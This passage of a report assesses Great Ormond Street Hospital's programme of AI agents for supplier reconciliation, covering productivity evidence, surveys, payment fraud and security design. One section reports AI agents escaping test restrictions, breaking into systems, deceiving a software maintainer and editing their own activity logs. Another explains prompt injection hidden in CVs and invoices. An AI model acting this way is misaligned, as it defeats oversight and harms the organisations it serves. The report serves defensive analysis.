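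The department's evaluation doesn't prove that Copilot fails to raise productivity either. Productivity wasn't its main focus, only 32% of participants returned a diary, and colleagues would struggle to notice a saving of a few minutes a day. At the Department for Work and Pensions, staff saved 19 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot trial*, and spent the time on planning, project delivery and mentoring. These are reasonable uses, but none would show up as more work completed that month.

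### Agents in hospital offices

Evidence on AI agents in hospital administration is much weaker than evidence on AI scribes. The best-known figures come from companies that sell the technology and seldom include an error rate or a comparison group.

Boston Children's Hospital is the closest match to GOSH, since it is also a leading children's hospital and uses AI on supplier paperwork. OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026) describes AI that takes in invoices, routes them and handles responses. The hospital has more than 50 automations, which OpenAI credits with saving about 60,000 hours and more than $7 million in "redeployed labor".

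OpenAI, which supplies the hospital's AI, does not say who measured the hours, how they did it, or what period the hours cover. *The health systems turning AI into measurable ROI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeats the figures and dates them from the start of the hospital's partnership with OpenAI, so they may cover more than a year. In one year, 60,000 hours would be the work of about 30 full-time staff.

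The $7 million figure is also odd, because dividing it by 60,000 hours gives about $117 an hour, far more than a hospital normally pays an accounts clerk. Either many of the hours belonged to doctors and senior managers, or the hospital valued an hour at more than its wage cost. Either way, the invoice work probably accounts for much less of the $7 million than a reader might assume. "Redeployed" means that staff moved to other tasks, so the wage bill may not have fallen.

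Boston presumably finds the results acceptable, since it lets AI handle its invoices. GOSH could learn a lot by asking Boston how many invoices the AI gets wrong and how many it passes to staff. It should also ask which of the 50 automations are agents, because some may follow fixed steps.

Amazon says its call-centre product, Amazon Connect Health, saves 630 staff hours a week, equal to about 17 full-time jobs. This too is a supplier's claim about its own product, but such claims are easy to check in a call centre because phone systems record the length of every call. A hospital could compare average call times before and after introducing the product, then count how many patients rang back because the first call hadn't solved their problem. Call times alone would make a system that rushed people off the phone appear to save a lot of time.

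Becker's Hospital Review reports that some American health systems put their annual return from AI at more than $100 million. The health systems calculated these figures themselves and included many kinds of AI, so the figures can't show what an agent in a finance office is worth.

DRIVE could apply NHS T.E.S.T., the framework it developed during the scribe study, to all of these claims. The framework calls for randomised trials, large studies or well-powered NHS pilots before a technology spreads nationally. Boston's figures, as OpenAI presents them, would not meet that standard, but GOSH's agents might if the hospital publishes enough detail.

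### How new the programme is

The partners call Agentic Hospital the first programme of its kind in an NHS hospital, but it is not the first use of AI on NHS finances. The invoice-reading system at Barts and the automated reconciliation of financial reports in north central London already do part of the same job. Two months before GOSH's announcement, Robinson (2026) reported in *Proximie, AWS, Deloitte Launch NHS Surgical AI Pilot* that AWS had another NHS project under way. That pilot aims to make operating theatres more efficient, though it may not involve agents.

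The Copilot deal is a more serious challenge to the claim. According to Microsoft, it lets NHS England and individual trusts build their own agents, including for financial analysis and processing. Quartz (2026) reported that 200,000 staff were due to get Copilot in the first six months, so some trust may well have built an unannounced finance agent before GOSH did.

GOSH's claim is more plausible if "kind" means a publicly announced programme in which a hospital builds several agents and tests them alongside staff before relying on them. That combination seems to be new in the NHS, and the testing is the valuable part.

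Early testing matters mainly because other trusts need the results. Robinson reported that the partners want to provide evidence for using agents across the NHS. The programme is due to end in October 2027, a year after the Copilot rollout was supposed to finish. By then, many trusts may have built agents and formed habits around them. GOSH could help them much sooner by publishing its test method now, along with a few hundred made-up supplier statements containing known errors, so that any trust could test its own agent on them.

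### Where the saved minutes go

A faster task leads to more care only if somebody is waiting and the person who saved the time can treat them. In the scribe study, doctors in A&E, where there is a queue, saw more patients. London Ambulance Service crews using the scribe spent 41 minutes with patients they took to hospital, down from 44, but saw 0.7% fewer patients per shift. Only seven clinicians took part, so the small fall may be chance. But a crew that finishes early can't see another patient until there is another call, and these crews also took longer to become available again after handing a patient over (about 15 minutes instead of 14).

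Some clinicians in the study used their spare minutes to see extra patients, while others caught up on email or went home on time. Going home on time is a benefit and may persuade a tired doctor to stay in the job, but it doesn't add to the day's output. One clinician worried about being expected to see more patients without a pause, because they also used the time spent typing up a case to think about it.

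A finance clerk's time can't become clinical time in any of these ways. If an agent saves a clerk an hour, the clerk can check another supplier's account, but the hour helps patients only if the hospital turns it into money and spends that money on care.

The savings may be small. Suppose a hospital reconciles 400 statements a month, and an agent cuts the work from 20 minutes each to an average of about 9, including the clerk's time for approvals and difficult cases. That saves 75 hours a month, or roughly half a full-time job. At £20 an hour, that time is worth £18,000 a year. The hospital saves that money only if it cuts overtime, uses fewer temporary staff or leaves part of a post unfilled.

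Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25 a run in Mercor's accounting test. At that rate, running the agent on 4,800 statements a year would also cost about $25,000, roughly the whole saving, before any charge for Hyland's platform. Ordinary statements are much simpler than Mercor's tasks and should cost much less to process. Still, labour savings alone look like a poor reason to use agents in this office.

The finance agents could directly save or take up ward staff's time, because nurses and ward managers spend some of it on orders, deliveries and misdirected bills. An agent that finds the delivery record by itself saves a nurse a phone call, but one that finds twice as many discrepancies and emails the ward about each takes time away from clinical work. GOSH should count the questions that reach ward staff during the trial, since this is the only way the finance agents are likely to affect clinical time.

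### Fewer payment errors

The best financial argument for the programme is that agents could stop the hospital paying money it doesn't owe. Hospitals buy so much that even a tiny error rate can cost more than the clerks' time. Suppose a hospital pays its suppliers £200 million a year and loses 0.05% of that, or £100,000, to duplicate payments, overcharging and unclaimed credits. An agent that prevented half of the loss would save £50,000, nearly three times the value of the clerks' hours in the example above.

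These figures are invented, and the argument depends on the loss rate. At 0.01%, the same agent would save £10,000 and might not pay for itself. GOSH may already know its rate from past audits. If it doesn't, the trial can provide an estimate.

The money could reach patients, because £50,000 a year would pay for roughly one nurse. It also doesn't depend on anybody working faster.

Unlike time savings, GOSH can measure this benefit during the parallel run. When the agent finds an error that the clerk missed and an accountant confirms it, the hospital knows how much money was at stake. Once both answers are on file, it can pass the case to the clerk and recover the money without affecting the comparison.

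The count should leave out errors that staff or suppliers would have corrected anyway. A supplier may refund a duplicate payment unprompted, and a clerk who misses a credit note in March may spot it in April. GOSH could withhold a random sample of the smaller errors the agent finds for three months and see how many of them staff or suppliers correct without its help. If they corrected 60%, the hospital should credit the agent with only 40% of the value of such errors.

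## What staff, patients and young people say

Trade press coverage of Agentic Hospital uses two surveys of NHS staff to explain why the programme is needed. ICT&health reported that 31% of NHS employees had experienced work-related burnout, and Robinson cited a poll in which 80% of healthcare professionals said their administrative workload had grown. The surveys give good reason to think that NHS staff are under strain, but they don't show that agents in a finance office would relieve a nurse or a doctor, because they didn't measure how clinicians' workload changes when software takes over an office task.

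### The 31% who feel burnt out

The burnout figure comes from the NHS Staff Survey (2026), which went to more than 1.5 million employees in England between September and November 2025. Of the respondents, 31.47% said they "often" or "always" felt burnt out because of their work, up from 30.26% in 2024 but below the 34.66% recorded in 2021.

The response rate was 49%. With more than 750,000 replies, chance hardly affects the result, but the half who didn't reply may differ from those who did. If 20% of them often felt burnt out, the overall figure would be about 26%, and if 40% did, it would be about 36%, which is a serious problem in either case.

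The question doesn't show what is wearing people out. Possible causes include staff shortages and abuse, and an agent that matches invoices can't do much about either. Only 33% of staff said their organisation had enough people for them to do their job properly, and 25% had suffered harassment, bullying or abuse from patients or the public in the past year.

Burnout rose in every occupational group, particularly among clinical staff, and was highest among ambulance crews at 39.84%, according to NHS Employers' *Beating burnout in the NHS* (2026). For administrative and clerical staff, the closest figure in the national results is for stress, which had made 37.57% of them feel unwell in the past year, compared with 46.02% of registered nurses and midwives. The administrative rate had risen 1.5 percentage points since 2024, while the doctors' rate had fallen.

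GOSH's own results show a similar gap. The hospital's *2025 NHS Staff Survey Breakdown report* scores each group from 0 to 10, where higher is better. On the "safe and healthy" measure, which includes the burnout questions, administrative and clerical staff scored 6.49 and registered nurses 5.58. If the aim is to help the most exhausted staff, these scores suggest starting with nurses rather than the accounts office.

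The finance department had the lowest morale of the 20 departments, at 5.09 against 5.87 for the whole hospital. This suggests that finance staff themselves might benefit from the programme, which is a better argument for it than the one in the trade press. The evidence is thin, since only 61 people replied and many of them probably never see a supplier's statement. Agents could help if morale is low because of hours of repetitive checking, but not if the cause is poor management, and they could make morale worse if people fear for their jobs.

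### A survey from a company that sells AI scribes

Robinson's figure of 80% comes from a survey commissioned by Heidi, which sells an AI scribe. The polling company Censuswide questioned 1,000 NHS healthcare professionals, excluding trainees, according to *Nine in 10 NHS staff use AI in their work, survey says* (Lagonsin, 2026). They reported spending an average of 1.3 hours on administration on top of a full day of patient care. Robinson included both numbers in a list of five key statistics about GOSH's initiative, so a hurried reader could mistake them for findings about the programme.

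Heidi has a lot to gain from the results. In July 2026, a month before publishing them, it agreed a deal to supply its software across the NHS in the Midlands (Robinson, 2026, in *Survey*). Its own article on the findings (Firmin-Guion, 2026, in *UK Pressure points*) appears on a page that invites readers to sign up for the product.

A sponsor can influence which questions people answer and which results lead the press release, though this doesn't make the numbers false. Heidi's headline is that nine in ten NHS healthcare professionals "now use AI in their clinical work". Lagonsin reports that a third used it often and 10% had never used it in a clinical setting, so the nine in ten seems to include anyone who had tried it even once. Heidi also reports that 94% had increased their use or kept it the same, which could include people who had never used AI and still didn't.

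A 2025 survey by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners found much lower use, with 28% of GPs using AI in any part of their clinical practice, according to King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026). GPs are only one part of Heidi's sample, and use has surely grown since then, but the gap is wide enough to treat Heidi's figure as the top of the plausible range.

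The complaint about paperwork is easier to believe because doctors have made it to their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), which has nothing to sell. The GMC's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* reports that 41% of doctors struggled at least weekly to give the care they wanted. They commonly blamed bureaucracy and administration, along with short staffing and heavy workloads. The figure of 1.3 hours is best treated as a rough estimate, since it depends on people's own reports of how they spend their day.

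In Heidi's survey, 56% of respondents named clinical documentation as a main source of pressure. GPs most often mentioned referrals and letters, and surgeons chasing test results (67%). A scribe can help with notes, but chasing a test result would suit an agent better, because it means checking one system, finding nothing, contacting the laboratory and checking again the next day. If GOSH wants its agents to save clinicians' time, chasing results is a more promising task than supplier reconciliation, though a missed result could harm a child.

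### What staff would change

In a YouGov survey for NHS Shared Business Services (NHS SBS), 51% of NHS staff said administration increased their stress or burnout, according to Healthcare Management's *Over a quarter of NHS staff spend a day a week*. When asked which changes would make a practical difference, 26% chose more automation of routine tasks. More chose systems and processes that join up across teams and organisations (67%), standard processes across the NHS (56%) and more reliable systems (45%).

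NHS SBS supplies finance services, so it would gain from more standardisation. But the order of preferences makes sense, because a nurse who types the same order number into two systems would rather type it once than have a program type it the second time.

Agents could still meet part of that demand. An agent that looked up the order in one system and the delivery in another would save staff from doing so, even if the systems stayed separate. But the hospital would then have less reason to connect them properly, and would have to keep paying for the agent.

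### Jobs in the finance office

No health union appears to have commented publicly on the programme, and GOSH has not published its finance staff's views on it. Those views matter most at this stage because the agents will copy the finance staff's work.

Questions about jobs are reasonable, because the hours that agents save will save the hospital money only if it pays for less staff time. GOSH talks about freeing up capacity for staff, which could mean that the same people do more interesting work or that the hospital employs fewer people.

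The answer could affect the trial's results as well as morale. During the parallel run, a clerk who expects to lose a job to the agent may check each account more carefully than usual, which would make the agent look worse than it would against the clerk's normal work. Once staff start using the agents' output, the clerks will be the first to notice a strange explanation or a wrongly matched invoice, and the hospital needs them to report it.

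The staff survey gives some cause for concern about GOSH's finance department, which scored 6.05 on whether staff have a voice, against 6.67 for the hospital. This was also the lowest score of the 20 departments. The measure covers whether people feel involved in decisions about changes to their work and feel safe raising concerns. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Staff surveys* reports that 88% of staff across the hospital said it encourages them to report errors, near misses or incidents, so finance may be an exception to a generally good culture. Telling the clerks what will happen to their posts before the scored part of the trial begins would be fair to them and make the comparison more reliable.

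### The public on AI in the NHS

In the best recent poll of the public, King's College London and the polling company Focaldata asked 2,093 UK adults in March 2026 whether the NHS should use AI to help with clinical decisions. After the results were weighted to match the population, 37% were in favour and 38% against. More people were strongly against (15%) than strongly in favour (8%). NHS workers were less likely to be opposed (29%) than other people (39%).

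The results can't show what people think of an agent that reads invoices. Few would probably object to it, since their main worry about clinical AI was whether it was safe and accurate, followed by the fear that it would make care feel less human. Older polling found that the public wants a human to stay "in the loop" for many uses of AI in healthcare, while most NHS staff supported its use in patient care, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Majority of NHS staff support using AI in patient care*.

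One of the questions from King's College London is still relevant to the finance office. Half the sample had to choose between AI that saves the NHS money and AI that frees clinicians' time for other tasks. Of these, 54% preferred to free clinicians' time and 24% preferred to save money. In the other half, 74% put better care ahead of savings. Supplier reconciliation mostly saves money, the less popular aim. But the poll didn't include an option GOSH could offer, which is to spend the savings on care. The hospital would find it much easier to explain the agents to families if it could say what it had bought with the first £50,000 saved.

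The public is likely to want conditions on any later clinical use. Three quarters (76%) wanted AI tools used in patient care to be officially approved and regulated, even if that delayed them. For each of four possible NHS uses of AI, between 58% and 63% wanted the NHS to tell them in advance and let them opt out.

People trust the NHS more than other public bodies to use AI responsibly. In a poll for the software company Appian, more than 63% trusted the NHS to do so, compared with 39% for central government, according to Health Estate Journal's *NHS tops public trust rankings for AI use*. Appian is another sponsor with a commercial interest in AI, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

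### Young people at GOSH

The main record of what GOSH's young people think about AI is a one-hour online workshop called AI&me. *Perceptions and attitudes of Children and Young People to Artificial Intelligence* (Visram, Leyden and colleagues, 2021) reports that 21 members of the hospital's Young Persons' Advisory Group, aged 10 to 21, took part. They anonymously scored nine imagined uses of technology on a ten-point scale and made 128 comments. In *What do young people want from Artificial Intelligence in healthcare?* (2022), the hospital published a chart, drawn from the same workshop scores, of how comfortable they were with each use.

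| Imagined use | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robots | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Sensors to reduce overcrowding | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Virtual reality visits | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 3D-printed organs | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| AI-powered nurses | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Scores varied most for printed organs, which had the largest standard deviation, so the group was probably split between participants who were very comfortable with them and others who were not at all. If all 21 participants scored the AI-powered nurses, the 95% confidence interval for that average is about 1.4 to 3.4. The dislike is therefore clear even in such a small group, but the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

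None of the nine uses was office work, so the scores don't show whether young people would mind an AI agent working in accounts. In their comments, many wanted AI to help staff and not replace them, and one participant disliked "the idea of robots taking jobs". Another was happy for AI to look at scans but "definitely not for decision making or patient interaction". Participants also asked whether doctors could overrule AI and what would happen if a robot made a mistake. One raised the issue of automation bias by asking, "Would the robot get the benefit of the doubt?"

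They also wanted the hospital to be open about where it already uses AI, and to share success stories and accounts of what went wrong and how staff fixed it. GOSH could do this for the finance agents by publishing a few of the agents' mistakes in plain language.

The participants were not typical patients, because they had already joined a group that advises on research. Neil Sebire, then director of DRIVE, was one of the two people who ran the session. Visram and colleagues call the work exploratory and acknowledge that an hour online limited the depth of discussion. The session also took place before ChatGPT existed, when few participants could have had a real conversation with an AI model.

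In the King's College London poll, 49% of 18- to 24-year-olds opposed AI in clinical decisions, more than in any other age group, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. Most of these young adults were teenagers at the time of the workshop. The result suggests that the group was wrong to think young people were generally more comfortable with AI than older people. Unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain their opposition, since 88% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 46% of people aged 65 and over. GOSH can't assume that its patients will welcome clinical agents just because they grew up with computers.

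The hospital could consult young people again. *Mechanisms that engage children and young people* reports that Oceiah Annesley, a co-author and member of the advisory group, wanted AI to be a regular item on the group's agenda and proposed a specialised AI group alongside it. Either group could review what the finance agents did and say what it would want to change before anything similar was used on a ward.

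### Asking again once people have used the agents

People can react to a tool differently from how they expect to. In a King's College London sample, 171 people remembered a health professional using an AI chatbot in their consultation, and 54% of them had been comfortable with it. Only 24% of the other people in the sample expected to be comfortable. The experience may have reassured patients, or professionals may have been more likely to use a chatbot openly with patients who seemed relaxed about it.

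Answers also depended on how the pollsters described the doctor. When they asked whom people trusted more to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke, 58% chose the doctor over AI. The share fell to 45% when the pollsters said the doctor was at the end of a long, busy shift.

GOSH can use surveys to learn what staff need, what worries them and whether they accept the idea of an agent. After a few months of real use, it could also ask its clerks whether the agents' explanations are clear and whether they want to keep the agents. It shouldn't read much into small changes, though, because with 61 replies from finance, the burnout rate would move by more than six percentage points if four people changed their answer.

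Enthusiastic answers would not prove that the agents work, just as user satisfaction did not prove that Copilot raised productivity. A clerk can judge whether an agent is pleasant to work with, but not how many errors it missed.

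## Errors, fraud and attacks in automated paperwork

Most problems in a hospital's accounts arise without AI, such as paying an invoice twice, paying for goods that never arrived, or sending money to criminals posing as suppliers. An AI agent that reads every statement could catch more of these problems than clerks do now, but it could also let them through faster. It also has a weakness that clerks don't, which is that it can mistake text in a supplier's document for an instruction to follow.

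### How much the NHS loses

Official figures for NHS fraud differ by a factor of more than 60 because one counts losses and the other estimates how much money is vulnerable. Fraud cost the NHS in England £101m over the five years to 2023/24, or about £20m a year, according to The Independent's *Fraudsters steal £100m from NHS as scammers target hospitals*. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Executive summary* estimates that £1.301bn, or 0.66% of the health budget, was vulnerable to fraud, bribery and corruption in 2025–26. The largest part of that was in procurement and commissioning, which the Authority's *Procurement and commissioning fraud* puts at £442.7m out of £36.5bn of spending, about 1.2%.

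The government's health department, DHSC, describes the yearly assessment as an estimate of vulnerability, which can overstate the money actually lost. The procurement figure rose by £50.2m in a year, which the authority attributes to a new method and higher spending. The smaller figure, by contrast, understates losses because it leaves out undiscovered fraud.

Nothing in the official figures supports treating the 1.2% as money an agent would save, though a company selling agents could easily present it that way. For a hospital that spends £200m a year with suppliers, the claimed saving would be £2.4m.

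### Paying twice

The National Fraud Initiative, a government data-matching exercise, compares payment records from public bodies every two years. In England it found 819 duplicate payments worth £11m between April 2022 and March 2024, according to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022* (2025), and the bodies recovered 93% of the money. These figures include councils and other organisations as well as the NHS.

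The same report repeats an estimate that duplicates make up about 1.5% of an organisation's outgoing payments, which would be £1.31bn a year for the NHS alone. The estimate is probably too high, or includes duplicates that finance teams catch themselves, because otherwise the matching exercise would be missing well over 99% of duplicates.

One of the 819 cases cost Luton Borough Council £34,000, after staff confused suppliers with similar names. The matching exercise uncovered the mistake, and the council got its money back only by threatening legal action. GOSH's agent could make the same mistake in its first task by opening the wrong supplier's account.

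Participating bodies in Scotland identified 260 duplicate payments worth £1.1m in the latest exercise, up from 146 in the one before, according to Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026). But the software had already flagged 37 of the 260 in the previous exercise, and some bodies had been slow to review those results. An agent that flags more discrepancies will not help GOSH recover more money unless its clerks are given time to follow them up.

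Audit Scotland also warns about suppliers that appear twice in an organisation's files, because the same invoice can be paid once under each entry. An agent could check the whole supplier list for these duplicates, but so could much simpler software. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) gives duplicate payments as an example of what public bodies already use data analytics to find. The national exercise's 2022/23 fee for an NHS foundation trust like GOSH was £1,190. To justify a much higher price, the agent has to find duplicates that cheap matching misses, or find them earlier. It has a good chance of finding them earlier, because it can read statements every month and stop some payments before they leave the bank.

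There may be many more duplicate payments to find. Liberata's *Northern Care Alliance NHS Foundation Trust recovers £905,000 of duplicate supplier payments* credits the company's algorithms and an AI model with finding duplicates that nobody had detected before. The sum recovered by this one trust is not far below the Scottish total for two years. Liberata sells the supplier statement reconciliation it recommended doing more regularly, and companies tend to publicise their best results. But the trust did recover the money, which is firmer evidence than a projection.

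### Invoices for nothing

The NHS Counter Fraud Authority considers it "almost certain" that the NHS receives invoices for goods and services that nobody ordered. Some genuine suppliers also bill for more than they provide.

A fixed rule catches the first kind because there is no purchase order to match. A language model could do better on the second kind than either a rule or a busy clerk. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment diversion fraud* (2026) tells finance teams to check invoices against the contract for wrong rates, missed discounts and hidden charges such as "handling fees". A clerk with forty accounts to get through won't open a long contract for each invoice, but an agent could. If a contractor's engineer spent four hours on the ward and the ward manager signed for six, neither the clerk nor the agent could tell from the paperwork, because every document would show six hours.

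Dishonest staff can also produce documents that match each other. At Guy's and St Thomas', a London trust, a credit controller faked refund requests from patients and clients between 2016 and 2019. The trust paid out more than £218,000, and investigators stopped another £84,000. GOSH's first tasks don't include refunds, so this exact fraud couldn't occur in them. But whoever sets an agent's tolerances could use them to hide a payment, so different people should configure the agent and approve its results.

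Some frauds can be detected only by comparing many organisations. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority ran a pilot that applied machine learning to national and local NHS data, and specialists reviewed the results. Its *NHS counter fraud strategy targets £600m savings through new data approach* credits the pilot with more than £40m of savings in 2025–26, a figure that includes potential fraud as well as proven cases. GOSH's agent will have access only to GOSH's accounts, so it can't replace that work.

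### Changed bank details

In mandate fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and asks the hospital to send future payments to a new bank account. The hospital still owes the real supplier, so it pays twice, as NHS National Services Scotland points out in its counter-fraud guide.

James Paget University Hospitals, an NHS trust in Norfolk, lost £21,512.40 to a fraudster posing as a supplier. The Independent reported that the trust received two invoices for the same payment with different bank details. An official noticed and contacted what seemed to be the supplier, but the person who called back to confirm the new account was an impostor. The bank later recovered £19,000. At an NHS board in Cheshire and Merseyside, criminals got into a supplier's email account, used it to reset a password for the payment system and changed the bank details. The board lost £9,835 and recovered none of it.

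Great Ormond Street Hospital's agent should notice when two invoices have the same number but different accounts, because this only requires comparing fields. It would not help against someone who already had the password.

Supplier reconciliation can also reveal this fraud afterwards. A council in Northern Ireland lost £400,000 and believed it had paid a contractor until the contractor asked about missing payments, according to HSC Counter Fraud and Probity Services' *Payment Diversion Fraud* (2022). In such a case, the supplier's statement would list as unpaid an invoice that the hospital's ledger shows as paid.

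A payment made just after the supplier drew up its statement looks the same as a stolen one. An agent that has seen hundreds of these innocent delays may explain a stolen payment as another delay and close the case in seconds. A clerk might make the same mistake, but gets through fewer accounts in a day. A fixed rule would help. If a payment is more than ten days old and the supplier hasn't recorded it, a member of staff would ring the supplier, whatever explanation the agent has given.

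Fraudsters often send urgent requests at year-end or during the summer holidays, when staff are busy. An agent has an advantage here because it has no backlog to clear before going on leave. But if it had permission to change bank details, it could act on a convincing email overnight, and every later payment to that supplier would go to the wrong account until somebody noticed.

The agent therefore shouldn't have that permission. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority advises staff to verify each change through contact details already on file, after checking that nobody has recently altered them. They should also use Confirmation of Payee, a bank check that the name on the account matches the supplier. In the James Paget case, a person did check, but the check failed because the confirmation came from the fraudster. Criminals can now also clone voices, so a familiar voice on an incoming call doesn't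 prove who is calling.

The authority also suggests testing finance teams with fictitious requests to change a supplier's account. GOSH could send the same requests to its agent and see whether it passes them to staff. Waiting for real attempts would take too long because expensive ones are rare. An NHS campaign in 2022/23 prevented £33m of attempted payment diversion, including £14m from a single attempt.

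### Details the model makes up

When a language model lacks information, it can make up something plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to write, attributes this to training. Developers typically train models to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise the limits of their knowledge. An agent given the right documents may still draw on what it learned in training, often without any sign that it has done so.

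This kind of error is hard to catch in hospital letters. A summary that lists a medicine the child never took can read perfectly well, and a doctor has to remember the case or reopen the record to notice. The harmful advice left in the Kenyan clinics' notes suggests that staff may also not remove everything an AI model gets wrong.

Reconciliation is safer because most of its details are in a database. If the agent explains a discrepancy by citing order 4417, ordinary code can check that the order exists, belongs to that supplier and is for the right amount. Errors are harder to catch in GOSH's other early task, which may involve organising financial documents. Code can confirm that a supplier is real, but if the agent misstates when a contract ends, only a person or a second reading of the contract will reveal the error.

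### Agents that broke out of their tests

The most alarming agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests of what new models could do. In July, ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reported that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped their restrictions during a test of hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A month later the ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, described findings from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. Agents, mostly running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised the deception and refused. After people raised the alarm, agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless. The NCSC responded to such incidents on 4 August by warning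 of unauthorised actions and "human-like deceptive behaviour", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.

Nothing like this is likely at GOSH. The institute had switched off the models' usual safeguards and given them open access to the internet, and a hospital would do neither. An agent that matches invoices also has no reason to hack anybody. But an agent that can edit the record of its own actions would be a problem in a finance office too, because the audit log would be worthless when the hospital needed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise preventing agents from writing to the logs.

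The same guidance has an invented example that is much closer to GOSH's plans. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The example shows how granting broad access at the start for convenience could prove expensive later.

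### When a document gives orders

Prompt injection is text in a document or message that an AI model treats as an instruction. For example, if a company uses a model to score job applications, an applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model may follow that instruction, even though the company gave it the CV only to read.

In the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director there, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because a database can keep commands strictly apart from data. A language model can't do this because it receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can make attacks harder by training a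 model to give their own instructions priority or by marking which parts are data. Neither method creates a firm boundary, and David C thinks there may never be one.

A reconciliation agent is exposed to attack because its job is to read statements, invoices and emails from outsiders. These come from hundreds of suppliers, and from anyone who impersonates a supplier or has broken into a supplier's mailbox. The agent might follow an odd instruction in the small print of an invoice that a clerk would dismiss or report, and the text could be invisible to the clerk who later checks the page.

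Filters are a weak defence because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. It is better to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to limit what it can achieve. The article passes on the rule that a model reading somebody's text should have no more power than that person has.

### Keeping reading apart from paying

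A supplier may send GOSH a statement and ask about its own account, but it may not search the hospital's mailboxes, see a competitor's prices or change the ledger. By that rule, an agent shouldn't be able to do those things while it is reading the supplier's statement.

This is a problem because an agent has to search to be useful. To explain a missing invoice, it may need delivery records and internal emails. One way around this is to split the work, as in the following design.

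| Component | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One supplier's documents | Fill in a fixed table of numbers, dates and amounts |
| Investigator | The table and the hospital's own records | Propose an explanation and a correction |
| Clerk | The proposal and the original documents | Approve a change to the ledger |

The investigator never receives the supplier's wording, so an instruction hidden in a statement can't reach it directly. Ordinary code between the reader and the investigator should reject any table entry that isn't a number, a date or an amount in the expected form. Suppliers' emails to the hospital would also have to go through the reader. A malicious document could still make the reader report a wrong amount, but this would affect only the sender's own account, and a dishonest supplier could do the same by sending a false statement.

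Separating these two jobs makes the system somewhat less useful. If a supplier writes "credit for the damaged box, see Tuesday's email", the table has no field for it, and the case goes to a clerk. Teams of agents can also be less careful than a single agent, as seen in the tests of Anthropic's models. Security is still a good enough reason to separate the jobs, and one clerk can remain responsible for the whole account.

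An AI agent that reads outside documents should not be able to send messages freely, because an instruction in one of those documents could make it send hospital information to whoever wrote the instruction. When the hospital needs a copy of an invoice, ordinary software can send a standard request to the address on file.

In interim advice from August 2026, the NCSC says each agent should have its own identity, with access that expires quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If GOSH's agent logged in under a clerk's name, the log would show its actions as the clerk's. The NCSC also says a named person should be responsible for the agent and able to stop it at once, presumably using Hyland's AI Control Tower in GOSH's case. It tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. The NCSC is still working on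 formal guidance.

DIGIT's account of the same advice says that an organisation should decide how much autonomy the agent needs before doing any of this. An agent that only makes suggestions needs fewer controls than one that acts. The international guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. GOSH's parallel run meets that standard easily. An agent that settled accounts alone might still meet it for small sums, but one that could release payments or edit bank details would not.

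Human approval is the last of these defences and, given the risk of automation bias, shouldn't have to carry the others.

### Near misses

These cases show how a failure can happen but not how often, because nobody counts the attempts that went unnoticed or the thousands of payments that went through correctly. Reports of procurement and commissioning fraud to the NHS Counter Fraud Authority rose from 560 to 665 in a year, which could mean more fraud or more people reporting it. Audit Scotland attributes part of the increase in its own figures to better follow-up.

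GOSH's parallel run can supply the missing total needed to calculate an error rate, because the hospital will know how many statements the agent read as well as how many it got wrong. If the agent accepted a suspicious payment as an ordinary delay, the mistake would do no harm, since the hospital uses the clerk's answer, but it could be counted as a near miss. If the hospital reported, for example, three such mistakes in 2,000 statements, two of them caught by the ten-day rule, another trust would learn far more than it would from a story about one stolen payment.

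The count will be least informative about deliberate attacks. A criminal gains little by misleading an agent whose answers can't move money, so fifteen months without a recorded attack wouldn't show that the agent is safe from prompt injection. The partners would have to test that themselves by planting documents with harmless instructions in an isolated copy of the system and reporting how many of those instructions the agent followed.

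A hospital might understandably keep such results private, because they are embarrassing and a full description could help a fraudster. GOSH could send the technical details of any successful attack to the NCSC and the NHS Counter Fraud Authority, and publish only the kind of document involved, the agent's mistake and the check that caught it. This could help other trusts, which are getting tools to build their own agents and will receive the same kinds of invoices, sometimes from the same suppliers.

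## Data protection, safety rules and responsibility for mistakes

GOSH and its partners have promised governance frameworks but haven't published any yet. In the meantime, data protection law and NHS safety standards apply, although most of these rules are older than the technology. They place fairly few requirements on an agent that checks invoices and many more on one that reads patients' records or influences their care.

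### What "working closely" with the regulator means

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. Robinson says GOSH is "working closely" with the ICO but doesn't explain what this involves.

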